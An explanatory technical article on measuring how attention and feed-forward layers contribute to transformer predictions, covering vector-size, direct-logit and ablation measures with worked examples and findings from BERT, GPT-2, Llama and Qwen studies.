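# How much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to a transformer's predictions

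## What attention and feed-forward layers do, and three ways to measure their contribution

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it uses a stack of blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP or FFN.

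Knowing how much each kind of layer contributes to a prediction has practical uses. It helps people decide where in the network to look when explaining a behaviour, which parts they can delete with little harm to performance when shrinking a model, and where to make an edit. For example, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added an association that a small model lacked by writing it into a single spare piece of a feed-forward layer. The edit moved the wanted token from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on held-out text by a quarter of one percent.

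Published estimates of how much attention and feed-forward layers contribute differ a good deal, partly because "contribution" has at least three meanings. It can mean the size of a layer's output, the direct effect of that output on the predicted token's score, or how much worse the predictions get when the layer is removed. All three measures are based on the same few equations.

### One token through one block

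In the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model predicts the next word from the position of the last token, *it*. The model first looks up a vector for *it*, called the embedding, which had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and has thousands in large models today. The residual stream starts as this embedding, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

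Write $h_l$ for the stream at this position on entry to block $l$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the block used in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models as

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

The attention layer also reads the normalized states of the earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. Norm keeps the numbers in a workable range. In most current models it is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Norm changes only the copy that a layer reads, so the stream changes only by addition. This arrangement, called pre-normalization, is now the most common. The original transformer normalized after each addition.

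After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalized state with that token's column of $W_U$, which we can think of as the token's readout direction. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

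An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. At each position a head computes three vectors from the normalized state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $i$ it compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values accordingly:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

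Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the stream. At *it*, a head might put most of its weight on *chicken* and *road*, the two nouns the pronoun could refer to. Elhage and colleagues showed that giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the model joins the heads' results end to end before one large multiplication. Studies can therefore credit heads one at a time. A head divides further into channels, the individual numbers in its weighted value vector (64 per head in the original transformer). Each channel multiplies one fixed row of $W_O$.

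The feed-forward layer has a similar structure without the other positions. It contains many units, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions. Unit $u$ takes the dot product of the normalized state $z$ with its own read vector $w_u$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds that multiple of its write vector $c_u$:

$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(z) = \sum_u \phi(w_u \cdot z)\, c_u$$

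One can think of $w_u$ as a pattern detector and $c_u$ as what the unit writes when the pattern is present. Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which multiplies the first reading of the state by a second learned reading. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) and *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) both use SwiGLU in their test models. The layer's output is still a sum over units in this version.

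*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole layer, a head or a unit. Oskin uses the smallest components available, one feed-forward unit or one channel of one head, because both then have the same form, a number times a fixed write vector. A twelve-block model of the GPT-2 small design has 46,080 such components, and four fifths of them are feed-forward units. Feed-forward layers also hold about two thirds of a typical block's parameters. These proportions reflect design choices, and a prediction could still depend mostly on the attention channels.

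### Why "combination" and "transformation"

Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only part of the block that takes input from other tokens. If *chicken* affects the prediction after *it*, that information must have passed through at least one attention head. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights every time. Attention is therefore usually described as combining information across positions, and the feed-forward layer as transforming the information at each position.

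The labels describe where each layer's input comes from better than they describe everything the layer does. An attention head also transforms each vector it moves, using its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues separate this step from the mixing across positions. A head can also put most of its attention weight on its own position, in which case it moves very little information between positions.

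A feed-forward layer receives a vector in which attention has already mixed information from different tokens, and its nonlinearity can strengthen some tokens' contributions and weaken others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023). They mapped how strongly each input token influenced each position before and after the feed-forward layer, and took one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. A score of zero would mean that the layer didn't change the order of influences. The average over layers was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.21 in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, so the feed-forward layers reordered the influences only moderately. Layer normalization, which few people count as a contributor, reordered them more, with averages of 0.38 in GPT-2 and 0.27 in BERT.

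The design of the block also varies. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs as mainstream. For example, Qwen3.5 has one full attention layer for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a different mechanism for passing information between positions. OLMo3 has one full attention layer for every three that cover only a sliding window of recent text. The "attention layers" of such a model are of more than one kind, and *Does the Mixer Matter?* uses the more general word "mixer". In the GPT-NeoX family, which includes the much-studied Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward layers in a block work in parallel from the same input, so the feed-forward layer cannot use the attention output from the same block.

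### Size, direct effect and total effect

Since each layer only adds to the stream, the simplest measure of its contribution is the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert a_l \rVert$ or $\lVert m_l \rVert$. Csordás and colleagues divide each length by that of the stream it is added to, which gives $\lVert a_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$ for attention and $\lVert m_l \rVert / \lVert h_l + a_l \rVert$ for the feed-forward layer. Measuring length takes little compute and doesn't require choosing a target token. But length ignores direction, so a long vector may have no effect on which token the model predicts.

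The direct effect is measured on one token's logit. The final stream is a sum, and multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over sums. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write the logit as one term per component plus one for the embedding. Each component's term is the dot product of its output with the token's readout direction, and computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. The final normalization prevents an exact split into separate terms, because its scale depends on everything in the stream. The usual solution is to freeze the scale at its value from the actual run.

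The total effect comes from intervention. A researcher replaces the component's output with something uninformative (zero, an average, or its value on another prompt), lets every later layer recompute, and records how the logit changes. This is ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, put both effects in the notation of causal inference. If $Y$ is the logit, and an intervention changes a component's output from $z$ to $z'$, then

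$$\text{total effect} = Y(z',\ \text{later layers recompute}) - Y(z)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z',\ \text{all other outputs stay as they were}) - Y(z)$$

When $z'$ is zero, the direct effect is the component's term in the sum with its sign reversed. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to compute the direct effect in practice by subtracting the component's real output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding the replacement. To compute the total effect, one instead replaces the output at the component's own position and runs the rest of the model on the result.

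Only outputs at the last position can have a direct effect. If a feed-forward layer computes something about *chicken* at the position of *chicken*, a later attention head has to move the result to *it*, the last position, and the sum over components attributes the effect to whatever writes at *it*. The total effect does include the earlier layer's contribution, because deleting that layer would remove the information the later head moves.

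### A toy example in which the three disagree

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, the readout uses only the first, and there is no normalization. The embedding is (1, 0), so the logit starts at 1. The attention layer writes (0, 3). The feed-forward layer writes (2, 0) if attention has written to the second coordinate, and nothing otherwise. The stream ends at (3, 3), so the logit is 3, and the two layers together have added 2.

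| Measure | Attention | Feed-forward | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the output | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Direct effect on the logit | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Logit lost when the layer is deleted | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Attention writes the longer vector, but only in the coordinate that the readout skips, so its direct effect is zero. Deleting attention also removes what the feed-forward layer responds to, so the stream stays at (1, 0) and the logit falls back to 1. Deleting the feed-forward layer instead leaves the stream at (1, 3), and the logit is again 1. Each deletion lowers the logit by 2, so the separate losses sum to 4, although the two layers together added only 2. The 50% in the last row is each layer's share of that 4. As a share of the 2 actually added, each layer's contribution is 100%.

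These measurements are all correct. The two layers work like a pair of switches in series, so the computation itself offers no way to divide the result between them. Attention accounts for the whole loss if it is removed first and for none of it if it is removed second. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value of game theory does, gives each layer 1 and makes the contributions add up to the total, but the even split comes from the averaging rule. Measured size also depends on the choice of denominator. With the denominators of Csordás and colleagues, attention scores 3 and the feed-forward layer about 0.63, which would raise attention's share from 60% to 83%.

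The choice of measure matters in practice. An engineer who pruned by direct effect would judge the attention layer useless and remove it, losing everything the two layers contributed.

The toy model left out normalization, and adding it changes the results. With gain-free RMSNorm before the readout and everything else unchanged, the full model's logit is 1. It falls to 0.45 without the feed-forward layer but rises to 1.41 without attention, because removing attention shortens the stream vector and normalization then scales up what remains. Oskin found the same problem in GPT-2, where the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop in the raw logit was negative. To address this, Oskin tracks the gap between the logits of the target token and its strongest competitor.

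The losses from deleting layers one at a time can also add up to less than the layers contribute together. McGrath and colleagues sketch a circuit in which a second component outputs zero while the first one works and supplies the missing value when the first is deleted. Deleting the first then leaves the output unchanged, although its direct effect was the whole answer. They call this self-repair. In their other sketch, deleting the first component also changes nothing, because the second always cancels whatever the first writes.

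Trained models show both kinds of mismatch. In a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, like attention in the toy model. They had expected the total effect of deleting a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect everywhere, since deletion removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In Oskin's small model, too, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct effects on a prediction lowered the logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those effects.

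The measures sometimes agree. *Successor Heads* examines attention heads that turn an item into the next in its sequence, such as *Monday* into *Tuesday*. For the head it analyses, the direct effect is the largest part of the total effect, and switching between the two measures changes the results little. Such a head contributes to the prediction mostly directly, with little further processing by later layers.

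## Measuring the size of what each layer adds to the hidden state

Early studies of how transformers use context mostly looked at attention weights, the numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ that set how much of each token's value vector a head adds at position $i$. These weights are easy to extract, but they can mislead about which tokens matter, because a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. The scaled vector is also added to a residual stream whose norm can be several times larger. Researchers therefore began measuring the vectors themselves.

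### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens and how much the token keeps from itself. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words and which normalize after each addition. If $x_i$ is the token's vector on entry to a block and $X$ stands for the vectors at all positions, the vector after the attention layer is

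$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Attention}(x_i, X) + x_i\big)$$

The attention output is already a sum over tokens and heads, $\sum_j \sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)$, where $f^{(h)}$ applies the value and output matrices of head $h$. Normalization takes more work. In BERT it subtracts the mean $m$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a constant vector $\beta$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and $s$ is a single number once we have the whole input $y$. One can therefore normalize a sum piece by piece:

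$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\sum_k y_k\Big) = \sum_k g_y(y_k) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_k) = \frac{y_k - m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The split is exact as long as every piece uses the standard deviation of the whole. Kobayashi and colleagues then sorted the pieces into a part mixed in from other tokens and a part kept from the token itself, and defined the context-mixing ratio $r_i$ from their lengths:

$$\text{mixed}_i = g_y\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} \sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Big), \qquad \text{kept}_i = g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ii} f^{(h)}(x_i)\Big) + g_y(x_i)$$

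$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{mixed}_i \rVert}{\lVert \text{mixed}_i \rVert + \lVert \text{kept}_i \rVert}$$

They computed the ratio for every token and block on 992 Wikipedia passages, adding one part of the computation at a time.

| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
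| Value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Value vectors, residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The biggest fall in the ratio comes from the residual connection, which adds the token's own vector back at full length. An earlier method assumed that attention and the residual connection count equally, which would put the ratio close to 50 percent. The measured ratio is much lower, so the attention outputs must be much shorter than the vectors they are added to. Part of the reason is that the value and output matrices shrink their input, by an estimated factor of 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Attention heads also tend to put large weights on frequent tokens whose value vectors are short. Normalization lowers the ratio by a few more percentage points, apparently because its learned gains scale down the attention output more than the residual.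 In BERT-tiny, the smallest model tested, the matrices enlarge their input instead, and the average ratio is 37 percent.

An average of 18.8 percent means that the kept part is a little over four times as long as the mixed part. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers could replace many heads' learned attention patterns with uniform ones and lose almost no performance. Attention can still matter even when the mixed part is this small. If the two parts are at right angles, removing the mixed part shortens the vector by less than 3 percent but turns it by about 13 degrees, and such turns can accumulate over BERT-base's 12 blocks.

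The average also covers many positions where BERT can do well by reproducing the input token, since most tokens are visible and fit their context. At masked positions, where BERT has to infer the word, the ratio in the middle and later blocks was 19 to 30 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. A model that predicts the next token doesn't have that token in its input, so it might behave more like BERT at a masked position, but the study didn't test any models of that kind.

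The ratio compares mixing with preserving, and neither side includes the feed-forward layer. When a head attends to its own position, the result counts as preserving even though attention produced it. The 18.8 percent is therefore not attention's share of the block, with the rest going to the feed-forward layer.

### Dividing the final vector into four terms

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, did put the two kinds of layer side by side. They wrote BERT's vector for token $t$ as

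$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

where $i_t$ comes from the input embedding, $h_t$ from all the attention layers, $f_t$ from all the feed-forward layers, and $c_t$ from the biases (constants that the layers and normalizations add) together with the means that normalization subtracts.

In a model that normalizes after each addition, every later normalization rescales what an early layer wrote, and the terms have to include this. With $L$ blocks there are $2L$ normalizations, one after each layer. If $\tilde f_{l,t}$ is what the feed-forward layer in block $l$ writes, without its bias, then

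$$f_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{g_{2l} \odot g_{2l+1} \odot \cdots \odot g_{2L}}{s_{2l,t}\; s_{2l+1,t} \cdots s_{2L,t}} \odot \tilde f_{l,t}$$

where the $g$'s are the gains of the normalizations and the $s$'s their standard deviations at this token. The attention term has the same form, except that the products start one normalization earlier, at $2l-1$. Mickus and colleagues checked that the four terms add up to BERT's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$ per coordinate.

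To turn the terms into shares, they took the dot product of each term with the whole vector and divided by the whole vector's squared length:

$$\mu(e_t, v) = \frac{e_t \cdot v}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}, \qquad v \in \{i_t, h_t, f_t, c_t\}$$

This score equals the term's relative length times the cosine of its angle with the total. A long term at right angles to the total scores zero, and a term at a wider angle scores below zero. Because dot products distribute over sums, the four scores add up to 1, which relative lengths generally don't. The formula still doesn't account for the readout. In the toy example with two coordinates, attention would get the highest score, 0.5, although the readout doesn't use anything attention writes.

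Mickus and colleagues applied the formula to BERT-base on 10,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings, nearly 900,000 tokens. The input term dominates at first and falls to 0.045 by the last block. The attention term does not average above 0.3 at any depth and stays barely above the bias term. The feed-forward term is 0.4 or more in most blocks. The bias term is the largest at block 11 and makes up as much as 23 percent of the output, even though the biases carry very little information about the text.

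The paper points out a built-in asymmetry between the attention and feed-forward numbers. The feed-forward layer comes last in each block, so its output passes through one normalization fewer than the attention output from the same block. In the final block, the attention output is normalized twice and the feed-forward output once. Each normalization rescales the vector, and the extra one probably affects the size of the attention term. The numbers do measure the sizes present in the final vector, but two layers that wrote equally long vectors could still end up with different shares because of their order in the block.

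The feed-forward share also includes whatever the feed-forward layers add in response to information that attention brought in. If these layers were close to linear, one could trace their output back to the separate inputs. Mickus and colleagues tried this by fitting a linear map from each feed-forward layer's input to its output, but the map left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They call the feed-forward term, $f_t$, the main black box left in their decomposition.

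### What feed-forward layers do to the mix of tokens

In a 2023 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues partly analyzed feed-forward layers by dividing each layer's output among the context tokens that had contributed to its input. The output can't simply be split into one term per token because the layer's function $\phi$ is nonlinear, so $\phi(a+b)$ generally doesn't equal $\phi(a) + \phi(b)$. They instead used integrated gradients, a method that gradually raises all inputs from zero to their actual values and attributes to each the change in output it causes along the way.

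For a single feed-forward unit the method has a simple form. Say the unit's input is $S = r_1 + \dots + r_n$, where $r_j$ is the part that comes from token $j$. The functions BERT and GPT-2 use have $\phi(0) = 0$, and the credit for token $j$ works out as

$$\mathrm{credit}_j = r_j \int_0^1 \phi'(tS)\, dt = \frac{r_j}{S}\, \phi(S)$$

Each token gets the same share of the unit's output as it has of the unit's input, so the credits add up exactly to the output. The layer can still change which token contributes most, because $\phi$ scales some units more than others.

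In a simple example, two units apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Token A contributes −3 to the first unit and 1 to the second, and token B contributes −1 and 2. Before ReLU, A's contribution is larger, with length 3.2 against B's 2.2. The first unit's total is −4, which ReLU sets to zero, removing A's large contribution. The second unit's total is 3, of which 1 comes from A and 2 from B. B's contribution is now larger, although no information has moved between positions.

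The reordering in trained models is moderate on average but varies a good deal between blocks. In BERT-base it was strongest in blocks 3 and 9 to 11, and in GPT-2 it was strongest in the early blocks. Kobayashi and colleagues also looked at which pairs of tokens the layers strengthened most. One of the authors sorted the top 50 pairs in each block by hand, and many were pieces of a single word or words from the same expression or name. In BERT-base, the correlation between how much a layer strengthens a pair and how often the two tokens appear together was only 0.06 to 0.14, so simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern.

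Much of this reordering then disappears. Kobayashi and colleagues tracked the map of influences through the feed-forward layer, the residual connection and the next normalization, comparing it after each step with the map before the feed-forward layer. The difference grew and then shrank. In most blocks, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the layer's output, so adding it back restores most of the previous order.

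Normalization then cancels some of the feed-forward layer's remaining effect. Feed-forward outputs have a few coordinates with very large values, and normalization's learned gains tend to be small in those same coordinates. Leaving out the 1 percent of coordinates with the smallest gains reduced the average change caused by the feed-forward layer by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and to almost nothing in GPT-2, at 0.02. Most of the effect is therefore in a few coordinates that normalization scales down. The researchers interpret this as a sign of redundant processing. For anyone measuring contributions, the main concern is that the size of an effect just after a layer can be very different from its size one step later.

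### Relative length and direction in Llama and Qwen models

BERT is a small, old model that normalizes the hidden state after adding each layer's output. In current models that normalize before each layer instead, nothing rescales the hidden state between blocks, so each layer's output can be measured as it is added. Csordás and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B, measuring the length of each output relative to that of the hidden state.

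The design alone makes each layer's addition somewhat smaller relative to the hidden state as depth increases. At the start of training, all layers write vectors of about the same expected length, because each reads a normalized input. If these vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the hidden state is about $\sqrt{n}$ long after $n$ additions. A layer after a hundred others therefore adds a vector about a tenth as long as the hidden state. Training could make up for this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

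The measured relative contributions hold fairly steady through the first half of the network instead of following this gradual decline. They then drop sharply around the middle, most steeply for the attention layers, and grow again in the last few blocks.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each layer's output and the hidden state it is added to. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value that it removes part of what is there, and a positive value that it strengthens what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a stretch, and is mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. It then switches abruptly to positive at about the depth where the relative lengths drop. This suggests that the first half of the network adds and removes information, while the second half mostly strengthens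 what is already there. Methods for pruning whole layers use a related cosine, between the hidden state before and after a layer.

The paper gives two reasons to be careful with that reading. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a positive or negative cosine may not mean that a layer is strengthening or erasing any particular feature. Also, if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine doesn't show the new one.

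The evidence is also narrow, because the averages come from ten randomly chosen problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The study used mathematics because earlier work had found it especially sensitive to changes in the layers, and ordinary prose might give a different curve. Repeating the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results. In the Qwen 3 family, the later contributions fell less, particularly in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B was the only model tested in which early blocks contributed less than late ones. A drop in the middle of the network is therefore well supported for Llama 3.1, at least on this kind of text, but it isn't a general property of transformers.

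### Opposite effects on effective rank

The two kinds of layer can also differ in how they change the arrangement of positions relative to one another. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied this in 14 models answering questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a model of width $D$, let $\tilde H$ be the table of all positions' vectors after subtracting their average. The matrix $C = \tilde H \tilde H^\top / D$ then records how each pair of positions varies together. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ are its eigenvalues and $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_m \lambda_m$, the effective rank is

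$$\mathrm{erank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions along which the positions differ. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four holds 97 percent of the total and the others hold 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network, which Eliasof calls a bottleneck, and then rose again. The bottleneck can come early. In Qwen2.5-7B it was at about 11 percent of the depth, while the readout from intermediate layers was most accurate at about 74 percent. Training produces the bottleneck, since the effective rank in Pythia-410M was nearly flat across layers at initialization.

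Eliasof also compared the two kinds of layer at the bottleneck. Attention raised the effective rank and the feed-forward layer lowered it in all six settings tested. The usual descriptions of these layers suggest the opposite, since averaging over tokens should make positions more alike, and a layer that handles each position separately might be expected to keep them distinct. Attention heads may bring different information to different positions, but the result doesn't establish that this is the cause.

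Effective rank depends on vector lengths, because one position with a very long vector can dominate $C$ and push the rank towards 1. Eliasof therefore repeated the analysis after scaling every centred vector to the same length. The rank still had a minimum inside the network in 91.3 percent of cases, compared with 99.97 percent before, so long vectors can't explain the whole pattern. But the check tested only this bottleneck, not the opposite effects of the two layers. Those effects also apply at only one depth, and a layer could change the rank a lot without changing the model's answer.

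### The first token's short but influential vectors

Within an attention layer, too, length can mislead. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured what each source token adds to an attention layer's output. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix, and $o_i$ the attention layer's output at position $i$. The contribution weight of token $j$ through a given head is

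$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} \tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

This is the importance formula of Mickus and colleagues, applied to tokens and heads instead of layers. The weights sum to 1 over all heads and tokens.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the weights track anything the model uses by ranking tokens with several measures and deleting the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. With a better measure, deleting the top tokens should do more damage and deleting the bottom ones less. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, contribution weights did better on both tests than raw attention weights or attention weights multiplied by vector length. Taking direction into account brought the largest improvement.

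Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore left such tokens out of the main deletion tests. They then used $R^2$, the fraction of the variation a factor explains, to measure how well each factor predicts the contribution weight in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Factor or product of factors | First token | All later tokens |
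|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Relative length | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.73 | 0.02 |

For later tokens, the attention weight explains nearly half of the variation, and weight and direction together explain most of it. For the first token, the weight explains almost none. Pooling all tokens lowers the $R^2$ for attention weight alone to 0.06, so a study that averages over every position would miss both patterns.

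The first token's value vectors are already short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled them down step by step to zero in layers 2 to 30, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, rose at every step. Shortening the vectors should have done little harm if heads attended to the first token only when they had nothing to add, which is the common explanation.

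The directions of the value vectors may explain this. Later tokens' value vectors point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the first token's points slightly away from them, with a cosine of about −0.2. When a head spreads small weights over many tokens, their vectors add up along the shared direction, and the first token's vector cancels part of the sum. According to the paper, a head's output is shortest when the first token gets less than all of the attention. For example, the first token's vector could have length 0.5 and the combined vector of the others length 1, with a cosine of −0.2 between them. The output would then have length 0.5 if the first token got all the attention, but only about 0.41 if it got 76 percent.

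Here a short vector is useful because it makes another vector shorter, but ranking tokens by vector length would put its token near the bottom. The same could happen between whole layers, and adding up the lengths would then count both the unwanted vector and the one that cancels it as contributions.

### Differences between training runs

All of these results describe particular trained models. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, asked whether training a model again would produce the same sizes. They trained six translation models. Three translated Russian into English and differed only in their random starting point. The other three also translated into English, one from Slavic languages, one from Indo-European languages, and one from a still broader set. They tested all six on the same 19,425 Russian and English sentence pairs.

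A translation model has a second type of attention layer, which looks at the source sentence, so Mickus and Vázquez used five terms where the BERT study had four. They recorded each term's relative length and its cosine with the whole vector, which multiply to give $\mu$. They also tried a second decomposition, which traces the vector back to the source sentence, the words translated so far and the biases. They measured each quantity in each model after every 1,000 training steps.

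If the sizes reflect what a model has learned to do, the three Russian models should have similar curves, but often they didn't. Two of them could differ more from each other than from a model trained on other languages. Mickus and Vázquez tested statistically whether the Russian models were closer to one another than other pairs were. Only half of the tests showed that they were, and all of those used the decomposition by layer type, not the one by source of the information.

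The link with translation quality was just as uneven. Changes in the sizes between training checkpoints often went along with changes in BLEU, a standard score for translations, but how closely depended on the run. For the cosine of the bias term, the correlation was 0.10 in one Russian model and 0.41 in another. Correlations for individual sentences were mostly much weaker, so a term's size does little to explain why the model translated a particular sentence well or badly.

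Six models are a small sample, and three runs of the same task give only three pairs to compare. There is also evidence of stability: the 2021 study of the context-mixing ratio by Kobayashi and colleagues included 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different starting points, and its main finding, a ratio far below 50 percent, held across them. The two results are compatible because a gap as large as the one between 18.8 and 97.1 percent can persist after retraining even if the exact share of each term changes. Researchers would need to check retrained models before treating attention's share of at most 0.3 in BERT, or the exact block where Llama's contributions drop, as a property of the architecture.

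### What a large vector does not prove

As the toy example showed, a layer can add a long vector without affecting the prediction. A layer that adds only short vectors can also be important. In Llama 3.1 70B, the later blocks change the hidden state much less than the earlier ones, yet Csordás and colleagues found them just as important for the token the model is currently predicting, though they have little effect on the tokens after it. This would fit with later blocks making small adjustments to the current prediction while earlier blocks prepare information for other positions, a difference that vector size alone could not have revealed.

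Mickus and colleagues tested more directly whether the largest term in BERT is also the most useful. They selected word positions as in BERT's training, with most of them masked, and tried to recover the word at each position from only some of the four terms. They did this first with BERT's own readout and then with a simple classifier trained on the chosen terms. They also trained classifiers to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

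| Terms kept | Word recovery, BERT's readout | Word recovery, trained classifier | Word senses, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Feed-forward | 1.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 22.2 | 55.5 | 66.0 |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
| All except feed-forward | 35.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 | 66.0 |

With BERT's own readout, the feed-forward term alone does worse than always guessing *the*, which would be right about 6 percent of the time. Adding it to the attention term lowers accuracy from 39.6 to 22.2 percent. Yet the feed-forward term contains the relevant information, because a trained classifier gets 53.8 percent from it, more than it gets from the attention term. BERT's readout does work on the sum of the feed-forward and bias terms, perhaps because the biases cancel a constant offset in the feed-forward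 outputs. A share computed separately for either term doesn't capture this dependence.

The ranking also changes with the task. For word senses, the attention term does best, and leaving the feed-forward term out of the full vector improves the result from 66.0 to 66.7 percent. The differences are small but were consistent over five training runs of the classifier. In BERT, the feed-forward term is the larger of the two regardless of the task.

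## Measuring each layer's direct push on the predicted token

Unlike vector length, direct logit attribution gives each layer, head or unit a signed number, which is positive if that component directly raises a token's logit and negative if it lowers it.

### Splitting a logit into direct effects

Let $h_0$ be the embedding at the last position, $u_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $\gamma$ the learned gain of the final RMSNorm. The logit of $t$ is then

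$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{\gamma \odot h_L}{\mathrm{rms}(h_L)} \cdot u_t$$

With the scale frozen at its value from the actual run, $r = \mathrm{rms}(h_L)$, one can combine it and the gain with the readout direction. The logit then splits into one term for the embedding and one for each layer:

$$d_t = \frac{\gamma \odot u_t}{r}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}_t = h_0 \cdot d_t + \sum_l a_l \cdot d_t + \sum_l m_l \cdot d_t$$

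Each term is one layer's direct effect, and the terms add up exactly to the model's logit. This use of the residual stream goes back to the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. The same step works for smaller components, such as a feed-forward unit, whose direct effect is $\phi(w_u \cdot z)\,(c_u \cdot d_t)$. Oskin also subtracts the vocabulary's average readout direction from $u_t$, so a component that raises every logit equally has a direct effect of zero.

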